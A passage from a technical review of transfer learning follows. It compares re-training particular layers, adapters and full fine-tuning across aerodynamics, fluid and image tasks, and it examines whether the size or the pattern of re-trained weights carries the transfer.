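*Adapting Automotive Aerodynamics Surrogates to New Vehicle Families via Transfer Learning* (Keum and Warey, 2026), a study at General Motors, comes closer to separating the effect of the re-trained weights' position from that of their number. Keum and Warey trained a transformer with 61.5 million weights on four families of vehicle to predict pressure and friction on the surface of a car. They then adapted it to a fifth family with 20 simulations, plus 10 for choosing when to stop training, and repeated this with each family in turn as the target. The simulation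 settings stayed the same, so only the shapes changed.

The table gives R² for pressure drag, the part of air resistance that comes from pressure.

| Method | Trainable weights | Average R² | Range over the five families |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Last two blocks and decoder | 6.8 million (11%) | −3.54 | −8.96 to 0.45 |
| Full fine-tuning | 61.5 million (100%) | 0.40 | −0.17 to 0.70 |
| LoRA in all parts of the network | 10.1 million (16.5%) | 0.85 | 0.83 to 0.89 |

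Re-training the last two blocks updated the same share of the weights as re-training layer 2 of the turbulence network, but it failed badly. Keum and Warey attribute the failure to freezing the part of the network that encodes the car's shape. The adapted network did poorly even on its training simulations, so overfitting was not the main problem.

LoRA, which adds low-rank corrections to frozen matrices, did change the shape encoder. On one family of large SUVs, the smallest version had 1.3 million trainable weights and reached an R² of 0.81. Re-training the last blocks, with five times as many trainable weights, gave −0.53. The location of the trainable weights mattered more than their number. But the two methods also differ in the form of the update, because LoRA restricts each correction to a few directions. Re-training only the shape encoder, without that restriction, would show how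 much of the benefit comes from location alone.

Keum and Warey argue that full fine-tuning did worse than LoRA because 61.5 million free weights overfitted 20 simulations. Another possibility is that training stopped too soon. It lasted at most 1,000 updates, and lower learning rates made full fine-tuning steadily worse on both families they tested, as one would expect if it needed more updates. They did not report results for a higher rate, so full fine-tuning might have come closer to LoRA with better settings.

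### Adapters on larger fluid networks

Freezing layers isn't always the better choice when data is scarce. *F-Adapter* (Zhang, Kang and colleagues, 2025) adapted a pre-trained network with a billion weights to several kinds of fluid simulation. It compared adapters that have more capacity at low wavenumbers than at high ones with LoRA and full fine-tuning. The error below is the size of the mistake divided by the size of the true values, so predicting zero everywhere gives an error of 1.

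| Relative error | LoRA (1.4%) | Frequency-based adapters (1.9%) | Full fine-tuning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Compressible flow, Mach 1, random start | 0.64 | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| Compressible flow, Mach 0.1, random start | 0.62 | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| Compressible flow, Mach 1, turbulent start | 0.68 | 0.45 | 0.24 |
| Magnetised fluid, 24 simulations | 0.98 | 0.63 | 0.42 |

Adapters matched full fine-tuning in only one of these four tests. Even with 24 simulations of a magnetised fluid, full fine-tuning gave a third less error than adapters, and LoRA learned almost nothing. Each simulation in this dataset is a whole sequence of states, so 24 of them may contain more information than 20 cars. But the contrast with the car study shows that the number of simulations alone isn't enough to choose between partial and full re-training.

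The best kind of added module also depended on the base network. On the billion-weight network, which works mostly on Fourier transforms of the flow, ordinary adapters beat LoRA in all four tests above. On a transformer adapted to simulations of shallow water, LoRA had an error of 0.40, compared with 0.62 for ordinary adapters and 0.15 for full fine-tuning.

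## Image classifiers: which layers to re-train

The fluid and aerodynamics studies each cover only a few shifts, so they do not show how the best layer to re-train depends on the kind of shift. Researchers have tested this more systematically in image classifiers. They re-trained one part of a network at a time on blurred pictures, unfamiliar kinds of animal and altered labels, and the best part to re-train was not always the same.

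### Where the custom of re-training deep layers comes from

Networks trained on photographs almost always learn Gabor filters and blobs of colour in layer 1, whatever the task. The last layer must be specific to its task, because each of its outputs stands for one category. *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?* (Yosinski, Clune and colleagues, 2014) measured where the features stop being general.

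Yosinski et al. (2014) randomly split the 1,000 categories of ImageNet, a collection of about 1.3 million labelled photographs, into halves A and B and trained an eight-layer network on each half. Then they copied the first n layers of network A, froze them, and trained the layers above on B from new random weights. If the new network classified B as accurately as network B did, the copied layers were general enough for both tasks. As a control, they did the same with the first n layers of network B, so that the task stayed the same.

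The control lost accuracy when the frozen part ended in the middle of the network, especially at layer 4 or 5. Yosinski and colleagues attribute this to co-adaptation, meaning that neighbouring layers had adjusted to each other during the original training and the new upper layers could not find matching weights again. The loss came from discarding the upper layers as well as freezing the lower ones, since a control that kept its upper weights would simply have been network B. Re-training one layer of a turbulence network avoids this problem, at least at the start, because all the other layers keep their trained weights.

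Layers 1 and 2 of network A transferred to B almost perfectly. With three to five layers frozen, most of the drop in accuracy came from separating layers that had co-adapted during training. With six or seven frozen, most of it came from features that were too specific to A's task. Freezing all seven layers lowered accuracy by about 8 percentage points, from 62.5%. The drop rose to 25 points when A was trained only on man-made objects and B only on natural ones.

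Training the copied layers along with the new ones removed both losses. The resulting networks beat network B by 1.6 points on average, although B had about 645,000 images of its own to train on. Longer training does not explain the gain, because a control trained for just as long on B's images alone scored 1.4 points lower than these networks.

These results support freezing shallow layers when the categories change but the pictures stay similar. They don't show which layers to re-train when the pictures change too, because A and B both consisted of ordinary photographs. The experiment also used too many images to test the main reason for freezing layers, a shortage of target data.

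### Re-training one block at a time

Lee and colleagues covered both of these missing conditions. Most of their networks consist of three or four blocks of convolutional layers and a last layer. They re-trained each part alone on a small target sample and compared it with full fine-tuning, for seven shifts of three kinds:

- In CIFAR-C and ImageNet-C, the target pictures contain noise, blur or other corruption.
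- In Living-17 and Entity-30, the categories stay the same but their members change. The category "bear", for example, might contain black bears in the base system and polar bears in the target system.
- In CIFAR-Flip, Waterbirds and CelebA, the pictures stay similar but their relation to the labels changes. CIFAR-Flip reverses the order of the ten labels. The other two break a link between the label and an irrelevant feature, such as the background behind a bird.

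| Accuracy (%) | Target images | Base network | Full fine-tuning | Best single part |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-C | 1,000 | 52.6 | 79.9 | 82.8 (first block) |
| ImageNet-C | 5,000 | 18.2 | 50.7 | 51.6 (first block) |
| Living-17 | 850 | 80.7 | 92.8 | 93.2 (middle block) |
| Entity-30 | 1,500 | 58.6 | 79.3 | 81.2 (middle block) |
| CIFAR-Flip | – | 0 | 85.9 | 93.8 (last layer) |
| Waterbirds | 400 | 31.7 | 88.0 | 89.9 (last layer) |
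| CelebA | 400 | 27.8 | 82.2 | 86.2 (last layer) |

Re-training worked best close to where the shift occurred. Corruption changes the pixels, so the first block can correct it before it affects the rest of the network. In CIFAR-Flip, reversing the order of the last layer's ten sets of weights would restore the original accuracy exactly. Full fine-tuning could have reached the same solution, but its accuracy was almost eight points lower.

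Even so, in all seven cases full fine-tuning achieved at least 90% of the improvement over the base network that came from re-training only the best part. On Living-17 the difference between the two methods was smaller than the uncertainty over three runs, and on Waterbirds it was not much larger. On corrupted CIFAR images, re-training the first block helped even with one image per category, and its advantage over full fine-tuning shrank as the sample grew. The regression formula predicts the same pattern.

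Re-training the wrong part of a network can give lower accuracy than re-training all of it. Lee and colleagues repeated the Living-17 test with a transformer that scored 65.6% before re-training. Its accuracy rose to 77.3% with full fine-tuning, to 86.1% with only a middle block re-trained, and to 72.6% with only the last layer re-trained.

They also created artificial shifts by adding noise to the weights of one part of a CIFAR-10 network, then re-trained one part at a time.

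| Accuracy (%) | Noise in block 1 | Noise in block 2 | Noise in block 3 | Noise in last layer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Re-train block 1 | 92.5 | 27.7 | 27.2 | 37.4 |
| Re-train block 2 | 68.8 | 92.6 | 46.6 | 61.0 |
| Re-train block 3 | 48.0 | 59.7 | 92.1 | 92.0 |
| Re-train last layer | 33.7 | 34.8 | 62.0 | 91.8 |
| Re-train everything | 87.8 | 91.9 | 92.0 | 91.3 |

Re-training the damaged part always worked, as expected, because some setting of its weights is certain to work well. Re-training blocks further from the damage usually worked much less well. Re-training the whole network was clearly worse than re-training just the damaged part in only one case, when the damage was in block 1. A change of data is a harder case, since it may not correspond to a change in any one block.

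Two shifts from real applications gave less stable results. One was Camelyon17, which contains tissue images from different hospitals. With a target sample of 100 images, the base network scored 86.2%, full fine-tuning 92.3%, and re-training only the first layer 95.6%. When Lee and colleagues trained both the base network and the adapted ones with a different optimiser, AdamW, the base network reached 96.2% without any re-training. This was better than every adapted network in the first comparison, and re-training the best layer added only 0.7 points.

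The target sample for the satellite pictures had one image for each of 62 categories. AdamW widened the gaps between methods here, although Lee and colleagues write that it reduced them. Full fine-tuning lowered the accuracy from 41.7% to 29.2%, while re-training the last three blocks raised it to 46.1%. With a larger transformer, full fine-tuning did slightly better than every partial method. The base network and the optimiser can therefore matter as much as the kind of shift.

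### When the last layer is enough

Re-training only the last layer is best suited to correcting for a spurious correlation, a feature that goes along with the label in the training data but has nothing to do with the correct answer. The Waterbirds dataset is an artificial example, made by pasting birds onto backgrounds. Only 56 of its 4,795 training pictures show a waterbird on land, so a network can do well by relying mostly on the background. Researchers judge such networks by worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the combination of label and background where they do worst. Lee and colleagues' base scores for Waterbirds and CelebA must be worst-group accuracies, because they are far below the 50% that guessing would give.

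Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, found that networks misled by the background had still learned to recognise the birds. They trained one network without any waterbirds on land or landbirds on water. Its worst-group accuracy was 38.4% on ordinary test pictures but 94% when a plain grey background replaced the scenery. A network trained only on birds with grey backgrounds scored 95.5%.

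The network had therefore learned features for the bird, but its last layer gave too much weight to other features. Kirichenko and colleagues replaced that layer with one trained on a small sample with equal numbers from each group. Worst-group accuracy rose from 74.9% to 92.9% on Waterbirds and from 46.9% to 88.3% on CelebA, where the label is hair colour and the spurious feature is gender. These scores were close to those of the best method that trains the whole network with group labels.

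Much of this success comes from the balanced sample rather than from freezing the other layers. In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) investigated why re-training the last layer had seemed to help even on unbalanced samples. They found that the successful methods had balanced the groups indirectly, for example by giving more weight to pictures that the network got wrong. When the new sample had the same balance as the original data, re-training the last layer gave no improvement. Their tests did not support their initial hypothesis that the original training had made the features of each category collapse to a single point.

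In Lee and colleagues' CelebA tests, full fine-tuning on 400 balanced pictures raised accuracy by 54 points, and freezing all but the last layer added another 4.

Re-training the last layer cannot make up for features that the network never learned. Kirichenko and colleagues built pictures with a handwritten 0 or 1 in the top half and a car or truck in the bottom half. A new last layer could identify the vehicle well if each digit had been paired with the same vehicle in 99% of the training pictures, but not if the pairing had held in all of them.

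ImageNet networks tend to recognise objects by texture rather than shape. When the two conflicted in a picture, an ordinary network classified it by shape 21% of the time. Re-training only its last layer on pictures with altered textures raised this to 34%, but training a whole network on such pictures gave 81%.

In *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) reproduced the Waterbirds result and then tried the method on photographs of skin lesions. Nearly half of the benign lesions, but none of the malignant ones, had a coloured patch next to them.

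| Accuracy (%) | Before | After re-training the last layer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Benign, no patch | 94.3 | 77.7 |
| Benign, patch | 100 | 95.8 |
| Malignant, no patch | 64.4 | 85.8 |
| Malignant, patch | 65.0 | 98.6 |

Le and colleagues report accuracy for the group that was worst before re-training, which rose from 64.4% to 85.8%. A different group was worst after re-training, so worst-group accuracy as usually defined rose only to 77.7%.

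Le and colleagues also looked for the cause in individual neurons. Some responded only to the lesion and some only to the patch, and the last layer can easily separate these. Others responded to the lesion when there was no patch and to the patch when there was one. No choice of last-layer weights can separate the two responses within such a neuron. The evidence is activation maps for a few examples, and they warn that the maps may be inaccurate.

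Re-training set 96% of the last layer's weights to zero in the skin network. Le and colleagues interpret this as the removal of irrelevant features, but their method penalises the sum of the weights' absolute values, and such a fit normally keeps no more non-zero weights than it has training images. With 240 images and 2,048 features, at least 88% of the weights would have been zero however relevant the features were.

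In *Adaptation of Foundation Models for Medical Image Analysis* (2025), training only the last layer gave the lowest score of all the strategies tested, 59.5%, where guessing gives 50%. *Layer by layer, module by module* (2026) reports that the features from a vision transformer's last layers degrade most when the new images differ from the original training data, and that a new output layer works better on features from the middle of the network. Leaving out some of the deepest layers can therefore improve accuracy even when all the remaining weights stay frozen.

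### Testing on a third distribution

The shifts above involve two distributions, one for the base system and one for the target. Kumar and colleagues added a third. They re-trained a general-purpose image network on one distribution, then tested it on that distribution and on another from which it had seen no labelled pictures. For example, they re-trained a network on satellite images of North America and tested it on images of Africa and Europe.

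| Average accuracy (%) | Full fine-tuning | Last layer only | Last layer first, then all layers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Distribution used for re-training (6 datasets) | 85.1 | 82.9 | 85.7 |
| Third distribution (10 datasets) | 59.3 | 66.2 | 68.9 |

On data from the re-training distribution, full fine-tuning did better than re-training only the last layer in five of six datasets. On data from a third distribution, used for neither the original training nor the re-training, it did worse in eight of ten datasets. The two exceptions were built to closely imitate the re-training data. The re-training sets ranged from 20,000 to over a million images, so a shortage of data can't explain the result.

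Stopping full fine-tuning at the best moment for the third distribution raised the average only to 61.3%, well below the 67.1% for re-training the last layer under the same rule. This agrees with the theorem of Kumar and colleagues, in which the error persists throughout training.

Three of the ten datasets, DomainNet, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A, account for most of the seven-point average advantage of re-training only the last layer. The average advantage on the other seven was only about one point. On DomainNet, full fine-tuning was also five points worse on the re-training distribution, so that dataset does not show a trade-off between accuracy on that distribution and accuracy outside it.

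Training the last layer first and then all layers did best on average in both tests. In the dataset that Kumar and colleagues examined, it also changed the features about 20 times less than ordinary fine-tuning did. The quality of the original features also matters, since full fine-tuning of an older and weaker base network could beat training only its last layer, even on a third distribution.

For transfers between physical systems, the first row of the table usually applies, unless the sample covers only part of the target system, as with the 30 consecutive days of gravity waves. The analysis in *Exploiting Layer Normalization Fine-tuning in Visual Transformer Foundation Models for Classification* (2025) similarly implies that success in re-training only the normalisation layers depends less on the distance between the base and target systems than on how well the sample represents the target.

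Labelled pictures from the third distribution can help more than a better choice of layers. On Living-17, Kumar and colleagues reached 82.2% accuracy on the unseen animals by re-training only the last layer, 4.4 points more than with full fine-tuning. Lee and colleagues started with a different base network that had a similar score, 80.7%, and raised that score by 12 points using 50 labelled pictures per category of the new animals.

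### Forgetting the base task

An adapted network may also do worse on data with the original mix of groups. When Kirichenko and colleagues re-trained the last layer, accuracy on such data fell from 98.1% to 94.2% for Waterbirds and from 95.3% to 91.3% for CelebA. This loss is partly intentional, since the background is a useful clue in the original Waterbirds data.

*Adapt, But Don't Forget* (Khan, Ganeriwala and colleagues, 2025) studies forgetting in a network that finds lane markings. The researchers trained the network on city streets, then adapted it to two targets, more varied and curved roads and airport taxiways. The network has a backbone that extracts features, a neck that combines features of different sizes, and a head that predicts the lanes. The scores below are F1 scores, which penalise both missed and false lanes and have a maximum of 100.

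| Re-trained part | Curved roads | Taxiways |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Biases of the head, or of neck and head (under 2,000 parameters) | 71.0 | 21.2 |
| Whole head (about 430,000 parameters) | 76.4 | 76.9 |

Re-training a few biases was enough for a fairly good result on curved roads, and the network still scored 78.6 on city streets. On taxiways the same method failed, and the score on city streets fell to 19.2. Khan and colleagues suggest this happened because road lanes usually appear at the sides of the picture and taxiway markings in the centre, so the biases had to suppress one and favour the other. Therefore, freezing nearly all the weights doesn't prevent forgetting if the few free ones control every prediction.

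Re-training the whole head solved most of the problem on taxiways, but Khan and colleagues got their best overall results by re-training the neck as well. When they started from the taxiway network, they also had to re-train the last two layers of the backbone. That network was trained on only 3,500 pictures, compared with 88,000 for the city-street network, so its features may have been less general. If so, the best layers to re-train depend on the direction of transfer as well as the pair of systems.

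Khan and colleagues avoid forgetting by keeping the original layers and storing a separate copy of the re-trained ones for each target. A second network identifies the kind of picture and selects the matching copy. A climate modeller who knows which climate the model is simulating could switch copies by hand. Other methods aim for a single network that works on both systems. *Proxy-FDA* (2025) describes several, including penalising changes to the weights or features and combining the adapted network with the original.

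### Choosing layers automatically

Trying every block takes one training run per block and some labelled target pictures to compare the results. Lee and colleagues tested two rules that need only one run. The more successful one, Auto-RGN, computes for each layer

relative gradient norm = ‖g‖ / ‖θ‖

where θ is the list of the layer's weights and g is the gradient of the target loss with respect to them. A large ratio suggests that the layer needs to change. After every epoch, the rule scales the ratios to lie between 0 and 1 and multiplies each layer's learning rate by its ratio, so most layers slow down rather than freeze completely. The other rule, Auto-SNR, freezes layers whose gradients vary too much from picture to picture.

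| Accuracy (%) | Full fine-tuning | Auto-SNR | Auto-RGN | Best single part |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-C | 79.9 | 80.9 | 81.4 | 82.8 |
| ImageNet-C | 50.7 | 49.9 | 51.2 | 51.6 |
| Living-17 | 92.8 | 93.5 | 93.5 | 93.2 |
| Entity-30 | 79.3 | 77.3 | 80.6 | 81.2 |
| CIFAR-Flip | 85.9 | 17.3 | 87.7 | 93.8 |
| Waterbirds | 88.0 | 86.3 | 88.0 | 89.9 |
| CelebA | 82.2 | 78.5 | 82.2 | 86.2 |

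Auto-RGN never did worse than full fine-tuning. It achieved about half of the best block's advantage on corrupted pictures but none of it on the two spurious correlations. Auto-SNR failed on CIFAR-Flip, probably because it froze the last layer.

The ratio in Auto-RGN also depends on how a ReLU network's weights are scaled. Halving one layer's weights and biases and doubling the next layer's weights leaves the network's output unchanged, but it doubles the first layer's gradient and so quadruples its ratio. The rule can therefore rank a layer highly because its weights are small rather than because it needs to change. Multiplying the gradient norm by the weight norm, instead of dividing, would remove this dependence.

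*Critical Damping as a Momentum Schedule* (2026) compares a gradient-based ranking of layers with all 35 ways to choose three of a network's seven layer groups. It re-trained layers to correct a classifier's 453 test errors rather than to adapt it to a new system. The ranking was good at identifying bad choices, since re-training low-ranked groups added 13 to 20 errors. But the group ranked sixth was in all three of the best combinations. An earlier version of the paper, written before the other combinations were tried, took a successful selection as evidence that the ranking worked. Subel and colleagues could test their loss landscapes in the same way, against all the combinations of layers that they re-trained.

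Searching directly for a good combination of layers avoids having to rank them. Davila, Colan and Hasegawa (2026), in *Bio-Inspired Fine-Tuning for Selective Transfer Learning in Image Classification*, describe each candidate combination by one number per block and a threshold. Blocks below the threshold stay frozen, and the numbers set the learning rates of the others. An evolutionary algorithm tests candidates on parts of the target data, then combines and varies the best ones. The method beat Auto-RGN and LoRA in tests on nine datasets. It tunes learning rates as well as choosing layers, so its advantage may not come from freezing. Giving full fine-tuning an equally long search for its learning rates would help separate the effect of freezing from the effect of tuning.

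The exact number of frozen layers may not matter much within a broad range. *Fisher-Guided Progressive Parameter Selection for Adaptive Fine-Tuning* describes a method that freezes more layers as training proceeds. Average accuracy on four datasets was 78.4% with 12.3 million trainable weights and 78.1% with 6.5 million, but fell to 73.2% with 1.6 million.

The choice of layers matters more when the target pictures have no labels. Lee and colleagues tested a method that adjusts the network after each unlabelled picture to make its predictions more confident. On ImageNet-C, adjusting all layers reduced accuracy from 46.5% to 1.8%, while adjusting only the first block raised it to 49.0%. Without labels, a network can become increasingly confident in wrong answers, and freezing most layers limits this effect.

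Rules for choosing layers without labels are still at an early stage. *Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Computer Vision* (2026), a survey, describes one called PALM, which measures how the weights affect the network's uncertainty and re-trains the layers with the smallest gradients, whereas Auto-RGN favours the layers with the largest gradients. The two rules don't directly contradict each other, because they use gradients of different losses, but the size of a gradient alone doesn't show whether a layer needs re-training.

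## Whether the size or the pattern of the weights carries the transfer

When Darman and colleagues re-trained layer 2 of their ocean networks, the kernels' amplitudes rose on average, but a before-and-after comparison cannot show whether the rise improved the predictions. Testing this requires changing the size of the weights without changing their pattern, or the reverse. Most experiments of this kind train the whole network from the altered weights, so their results are better evidence about the speed of learning than about the effect of re-training one layer.

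### Memorising random labels

In *Localizing Transfer Between Memorization Tasks*, Yu and Guth (2026) gave each of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training pictures one of ten labels at random. A network can learn such labels only by memorising them, so they measured training speed rather than generalisation, as the number of epochs a network needed to get halfway from chance to perfect accuracy.

Networks that had memorised one set of random labels memorised a second set faster. After the first five or so epochs, each further epoch of pre-training saved about one epoch on the second set. The saving was roughly the same when the second set used different images. Pre-training on images of random coloured pixels also helped, and for a range of short pre-training times it saved more epochs than it took.

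The network has six convolutional layers, each followed by a batch normalisation layer, and a fully connected output layer. To find which kind of weight the benefit of pre-training came from, Yu and Guth kept one kind of pre-trained weight, reset the others to their values before pre-training, and trained the whole network on the new labels. They then repeated this after scaling the kept weights in each layer by a single factor to restore their initial norm.

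| Weights kept | Growth in norm, random labels | Growth in norm, random pixels | Transfer | Transfer after rescaling |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Batch normalisation | × 1.05 | × 1.01 | Little | – |
| Convolutional | × 1.14 | × 1.19 | Substantial | Nearly unchanged (labels), weaker (pixels) |
| Fully connected | × 23.7 | × 14.4 | Substantial | None |

Growth in size therefore explains the transfer carried by the fully connected weights, but not most of the transfer carried by the convolutional weights. Yu and Guth point out that larger weights produce larger gradient updates at a fixed learning rate. Gradients pass through the fully connected weights before they reach the convolutional layers, so if those weights are 24 times larger, the gradients reaching the convolutional layers at the start of training are about 24 times larger too. This is much like raising the learning rate.

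The design of the experiment makes both results less surprising. The pattern of the fully connected weights linked features to one set of random labels, so that pattern was useless for a second, unrelated set. In the turbulence networks, however, the outputs mean the same thing in both systems, so the pattern of the last layer could well matter.

Because the network used batch normalisation, the size of its convolutional weights could have little effect. If all the weights in a convolutional layer double, the normalisation cancels the doubling and the network's output stays the same. Size can then affect only how fast the layer learns. The experiment is good evidence that the pattern of the convolutional weights carries the transfer, but it doesn't show that their size is unimportant in a network without batch normalisation, such as the turbulence network, where doubling a layer's kernels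 strengthens the signal to the next layer.

### The covariance of the weights

Yu and Guth also tried to find out which part of the convolutional pattern matters. They wrote each layer's weights as a matrix W with one row for each of its n outgoing channels, and used the singular value decomposition:

W = U S Vᵀ

covariance = WᵀW / n = V S² Vᵀ / n

The covariance contains the input directions that the layer responds to (V) and how strongly it responds to them (S), but not how each channel combines them (U). The transfer disappeared when Yu and Guth kept U and reset S and V, but some of it remained when they kept S and V and reset U. For roughly the first ten epochs of pre-training, keeping only the covariance worked better than keeping all the convolutional weights. With longer pre-training, the benefit of keeping the covariance stopped growing, while the benefit of keeping the full weights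 continued to grow.

Changing U also rearranges a layer's outputs, so they no longer line up with the next layer's weights. Yu and Guth corrected for this by rotating those weights to match. Without the correction, networks that kept the covariance retained less of the transfer.

The covariance of the filters had already explained nearly all the transfer in a smaller network. In *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?*, Maennel, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2020) pre-trained a network with one convolutional layer on random labels and scaled its weights back to their initial norm. They then replaced the learned filters with random ones drawn from a distribution with the same covariance. The network learned almost as fast with the random filters as with the pre-trained ones.

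Maennel and colleagues proved that, under simplifying assumptions, the covariance of the first layer's weights aligns with the covariance of small patches of the training images. This alignment can't be the whole explanation, because pre-training on random pixels still helped, even though random pixels have no correlations for the weights to align with.

Neither study separates the effect of strengths from that of directions. Yu and Guth always kept or reset S and V together, so their results do not show whether new directions would have helped if the old strengths had been kept.

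### Starting weights with only the right scale

Interest in the size of pre-trained weights goes back at least to *Transfusion* (2019), in which Raghu, Kleinberg and colleagues adapted ImageNet networks to diagnose eye disease from retinal photographs, and lung and heart conditions from chest X-rays. With around 200,000 training images for each task, pre-training hardly improved final accuracy but did speed up training.

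One experiment tested whether scale alone could explain the faster learning. Every weight was drawn at random from a normal distribution with the mean and variance of the pre-trained weights in the same layer, which keeps each layer's scale but destroys its filters. The large networks still learned considerably faster than from ordinary random weights. Shuffling the pre-trained weights within each layer gave a similar speed, so the exact distribution of the values made little difference.

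The table shows ResNet-50's final scores on the retina task. Each score is the probability, in per cent, that the network ranks a diseased eye above a healthy one.

| Training images | Ordinary random weights | Scale only | Pre-trained weights | Share of the gain from scale |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10,000 | 93.3 | 94.4 | 94.8 | 73% |
| 50,000 | 95.3 | 95.5 | 95.7 | 50% |
| 100,000 | 95.9 | 95.8 | 96.0 | None |

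The shares in the last two rows mean little, because the total gains are only 0.4 and 0.1 points. With 10,000 images the gain is larger, and scale seems to account for most of it.

The pattern of the weights also mattered, at least in the first layer. Reusing the pre-trained weights of that layer alone gave a large speed-up. Raghu and colleagues got the same effect with Gabor filters, which have the right kind of pattern without any pre-training. They generated the filters with a formula and multiplied them by one constant to match the size of the learned filters.

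Matsoukas, Haslum and colleagues (2022), in *What Makes Transfer Learning Work For Medical Images*, repeated the scale test on five medical datasets with four kinds of network. On 3,662 retina photographs, scale accounted for only 7% of ResNet-50's gain from pre-trained weights. On the same photographs, a vision transformer gained far more from pre-training, and scale accounted for 18% of that gain. On 327,680 pictures of lymph node tissue, scale accounted for 92% of ResNet-50's gain, but the entire gain was 0.012 on a measure that runs from 0 to 1. Matsoukas and colleagues conclude that scale explains most of the benefit only when the benefit is small.

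The learning rate may partly explain why scale mattered more in the earlier retina test. Raghu and colleagues used the same learning-rate setting for all starting weights, while Matsoukas and colleagues searched for good learning rates and used a higher one for ordinary random weights. If better-scaled weights help mainly by making updates larger, a higher learning rate would remove much of their advantage.

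Results on transformers also vary by task. Wu, Li and Liang (2022), in *Insights into Pre-training via Simpler Synthetic Tasks*, pre-trained a language model to remove repeated symbols from random sequences. Averaged over six later tasks, this gave 65% of the benefit of pre-training on real text. Random weights with the same mean and spread in each matrix as that model's gave 39%.

*Transformers Pretrained on Procedural Data Contain Modular Structures for Algorithmic Reasoning* (2025) reports that shuffling the weights within each layer removed much of the benefit of pretraining for addition and for finding an item in a long list, but less for sorting and language modelling. *Can You Learn to See Without Images?* (2025) reports that shuffling removed the benefit completely in vision transformers trained on generated symbols before any images. *Lasting Effects of Abstract Pretraining Beyond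 Perplexity* (Shinnick, Saratchandran and colleagues, 2026) reports that both shuffled weights and random weights of the right scale did much worse than the original weights on a multi-step reasoning task.

### Shuffled pictures and reset layers

In *What is being transferred in transfer learning?*, Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang (2020) altered the target pictures instead of the weights. They cut each picture into square blocks and shuffled the blocks, which destroys large shapes but keeps the set of pixel values. The smallest blocks were single pixels, and one version also mixed the colour channels. For each block size, they trained two ResNet-50s on 50,000 pictures, one starting from ImageNet weights and the other from random weights.

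On unshuffled clip art, the pre-trained network reached 74.3% accuracy, against 57.9% for the network that started from random weights. This relative advantage shrank for both clip art and photographs as the shuffled blocks got smaller, as one would expect if it came from reusing visual features. It did not shrink steadily for rough line drawings. The pre-trained networks also learned at a fairly stable speed for all block sizes, while those that started from random weights slowed drastically as the blocks got smaller.

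Neyshabur and colleagues attribute the remaining benefit to low-level statistics of the data, meaning the distribution of pixel values. But they did not rescale the pre-trained weights to a common norm, so the size of the weights could also explain the difference in speed.

They also measured the distance between the trained networks as the Frobenius norm of the difference between their weights. Two networks fine-tuned on clip art were 178 apart, and each was about 157 from the pre-trained weights. If the two runs had changed the weights in unrelated directions, the networks would have been about 157 × √2 = 222 apart, so the changes were partly the same. This doesn't show that the shared part was a pattern, because general growth of the weights would also be the same in both runs.

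In another experiment, the researchers took a network trained on chest X-rays and reset one module (a layer or small group of layers) to its starting weights. A large drop in performance means that the network needs the change training made to that module. Resetting the output layer of the fine-tuned network caused such a drop, as expected, because that layer had started from random weights. In a related test that added noise to the weights, deeper modules were generally more sensitive.

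Resetting a module undoes the changes in both the size and the pattern of its weights. If only one layer has been re-trained, resetting it restores the base network. To find out whether size or pattern carries the transfer, one has to undo one change and keep the other.

### A swap test for one re-trained layer

A kernel K is the product of its size, the Frobenius norm ‖K‖, and its pattern, K/‖K‖. Some training methods use the same split. One is Weight Normalization, from 2016, which learns the size and direction of each weight vector separately, as *Improving Neural Network Training by Decoupling the Magnitude and Direction of Weight* (2026) explains. For a re-trained layer, the split gives two hybrid kernels:

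new size, old pattern = ‖K(new)‖ · K(old) / ‖K(old)‖

old size, new pattern = ‖K(old)‖ · K(new) / ‖K(new)‖

The test uses two networks. In one, every kernel of the re-trained layer has its new size and old pattern. In the other, every kernel has its old size and new pattern. Each network's score is the fraction of the generalisation gap that it closes on the target test data. Neither network is trained after the swap, so the size of the weights can't affect the result through the learning rate.

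Re-training changed the kernel [0.1, 0.3, 0.1] to [0.2, 0.3, 0.2]. Its amplitude at the largest scale rose from 0.5 to 0.7, a ratio of 1.4, while its norm rose from 0.33 to 0.41, a ratio of only 1.24. With the new size and old pattern, the amplitude is 0.62, and with the old size and new pattern it is 0.56. So a change of pattern can account for part of a kernel's rise in amplitude even when the maximum of its spectrum stays in the same place.

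| New sizes, old patterns | Old sizes, new patterns | Likely meaning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Close most of the gap | Close little | The change in size carries the improvement |
| Close little | Close most of the gap | The change in pattern carries it, and the change in size is mostly a side effect |
| Close most of the gap | Close most of the gap | Either change is enough |
| Close little | Close little | The changes work only together, or the hybrid layer no longer suits the frozen layers |

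If the improvement came from the size of the weights, one could freeze the patterns in layer 2 and re-train only one multiplier per kernel, which would mean training 4,096 numbers instead of 102,400. *VectorFit* (2025) describes a similar method for dense matrices, which trains only the singular values and biases. Training the multipliers would also test the effect of size more fairly than the swap, because the swapped sizes come from a network whose patterns had also changed.

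In the turbulence networks, both hybrids might fail, because the new low-pass filters grew from nearly inactive kernels. The hybrid with the new patterns and old sizes would have filters too weak to have much effect, and the one with the old patterns and new sizes would amplify kernels that had no useful function.

The biases are part of neither the sizes nor the patterns, so it would be best to score each hybrid with the old biases and with the new ones. Another useful control is to combine the new sizes with random patterns. If this combination scored as well as the new sizes with the old patterns, the old patterns would not be contributing anything.

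A low score for a hybrid is harder to interpret than a high one, because the swap may have broken the match between weights that have to work together. In *Understanding Post-Training Structural Changes in Large Language Models*, He and Cao (2025) took a language model trained to follow instructions and, in its attention matrices, replaced one of the two sets of singular vectors with the set from before that training. Accuracy on school maths problems fell from 85.1% to 0%. When they rotated the old vectors to match the new set that remained, accuracy recovered to 84.5%.

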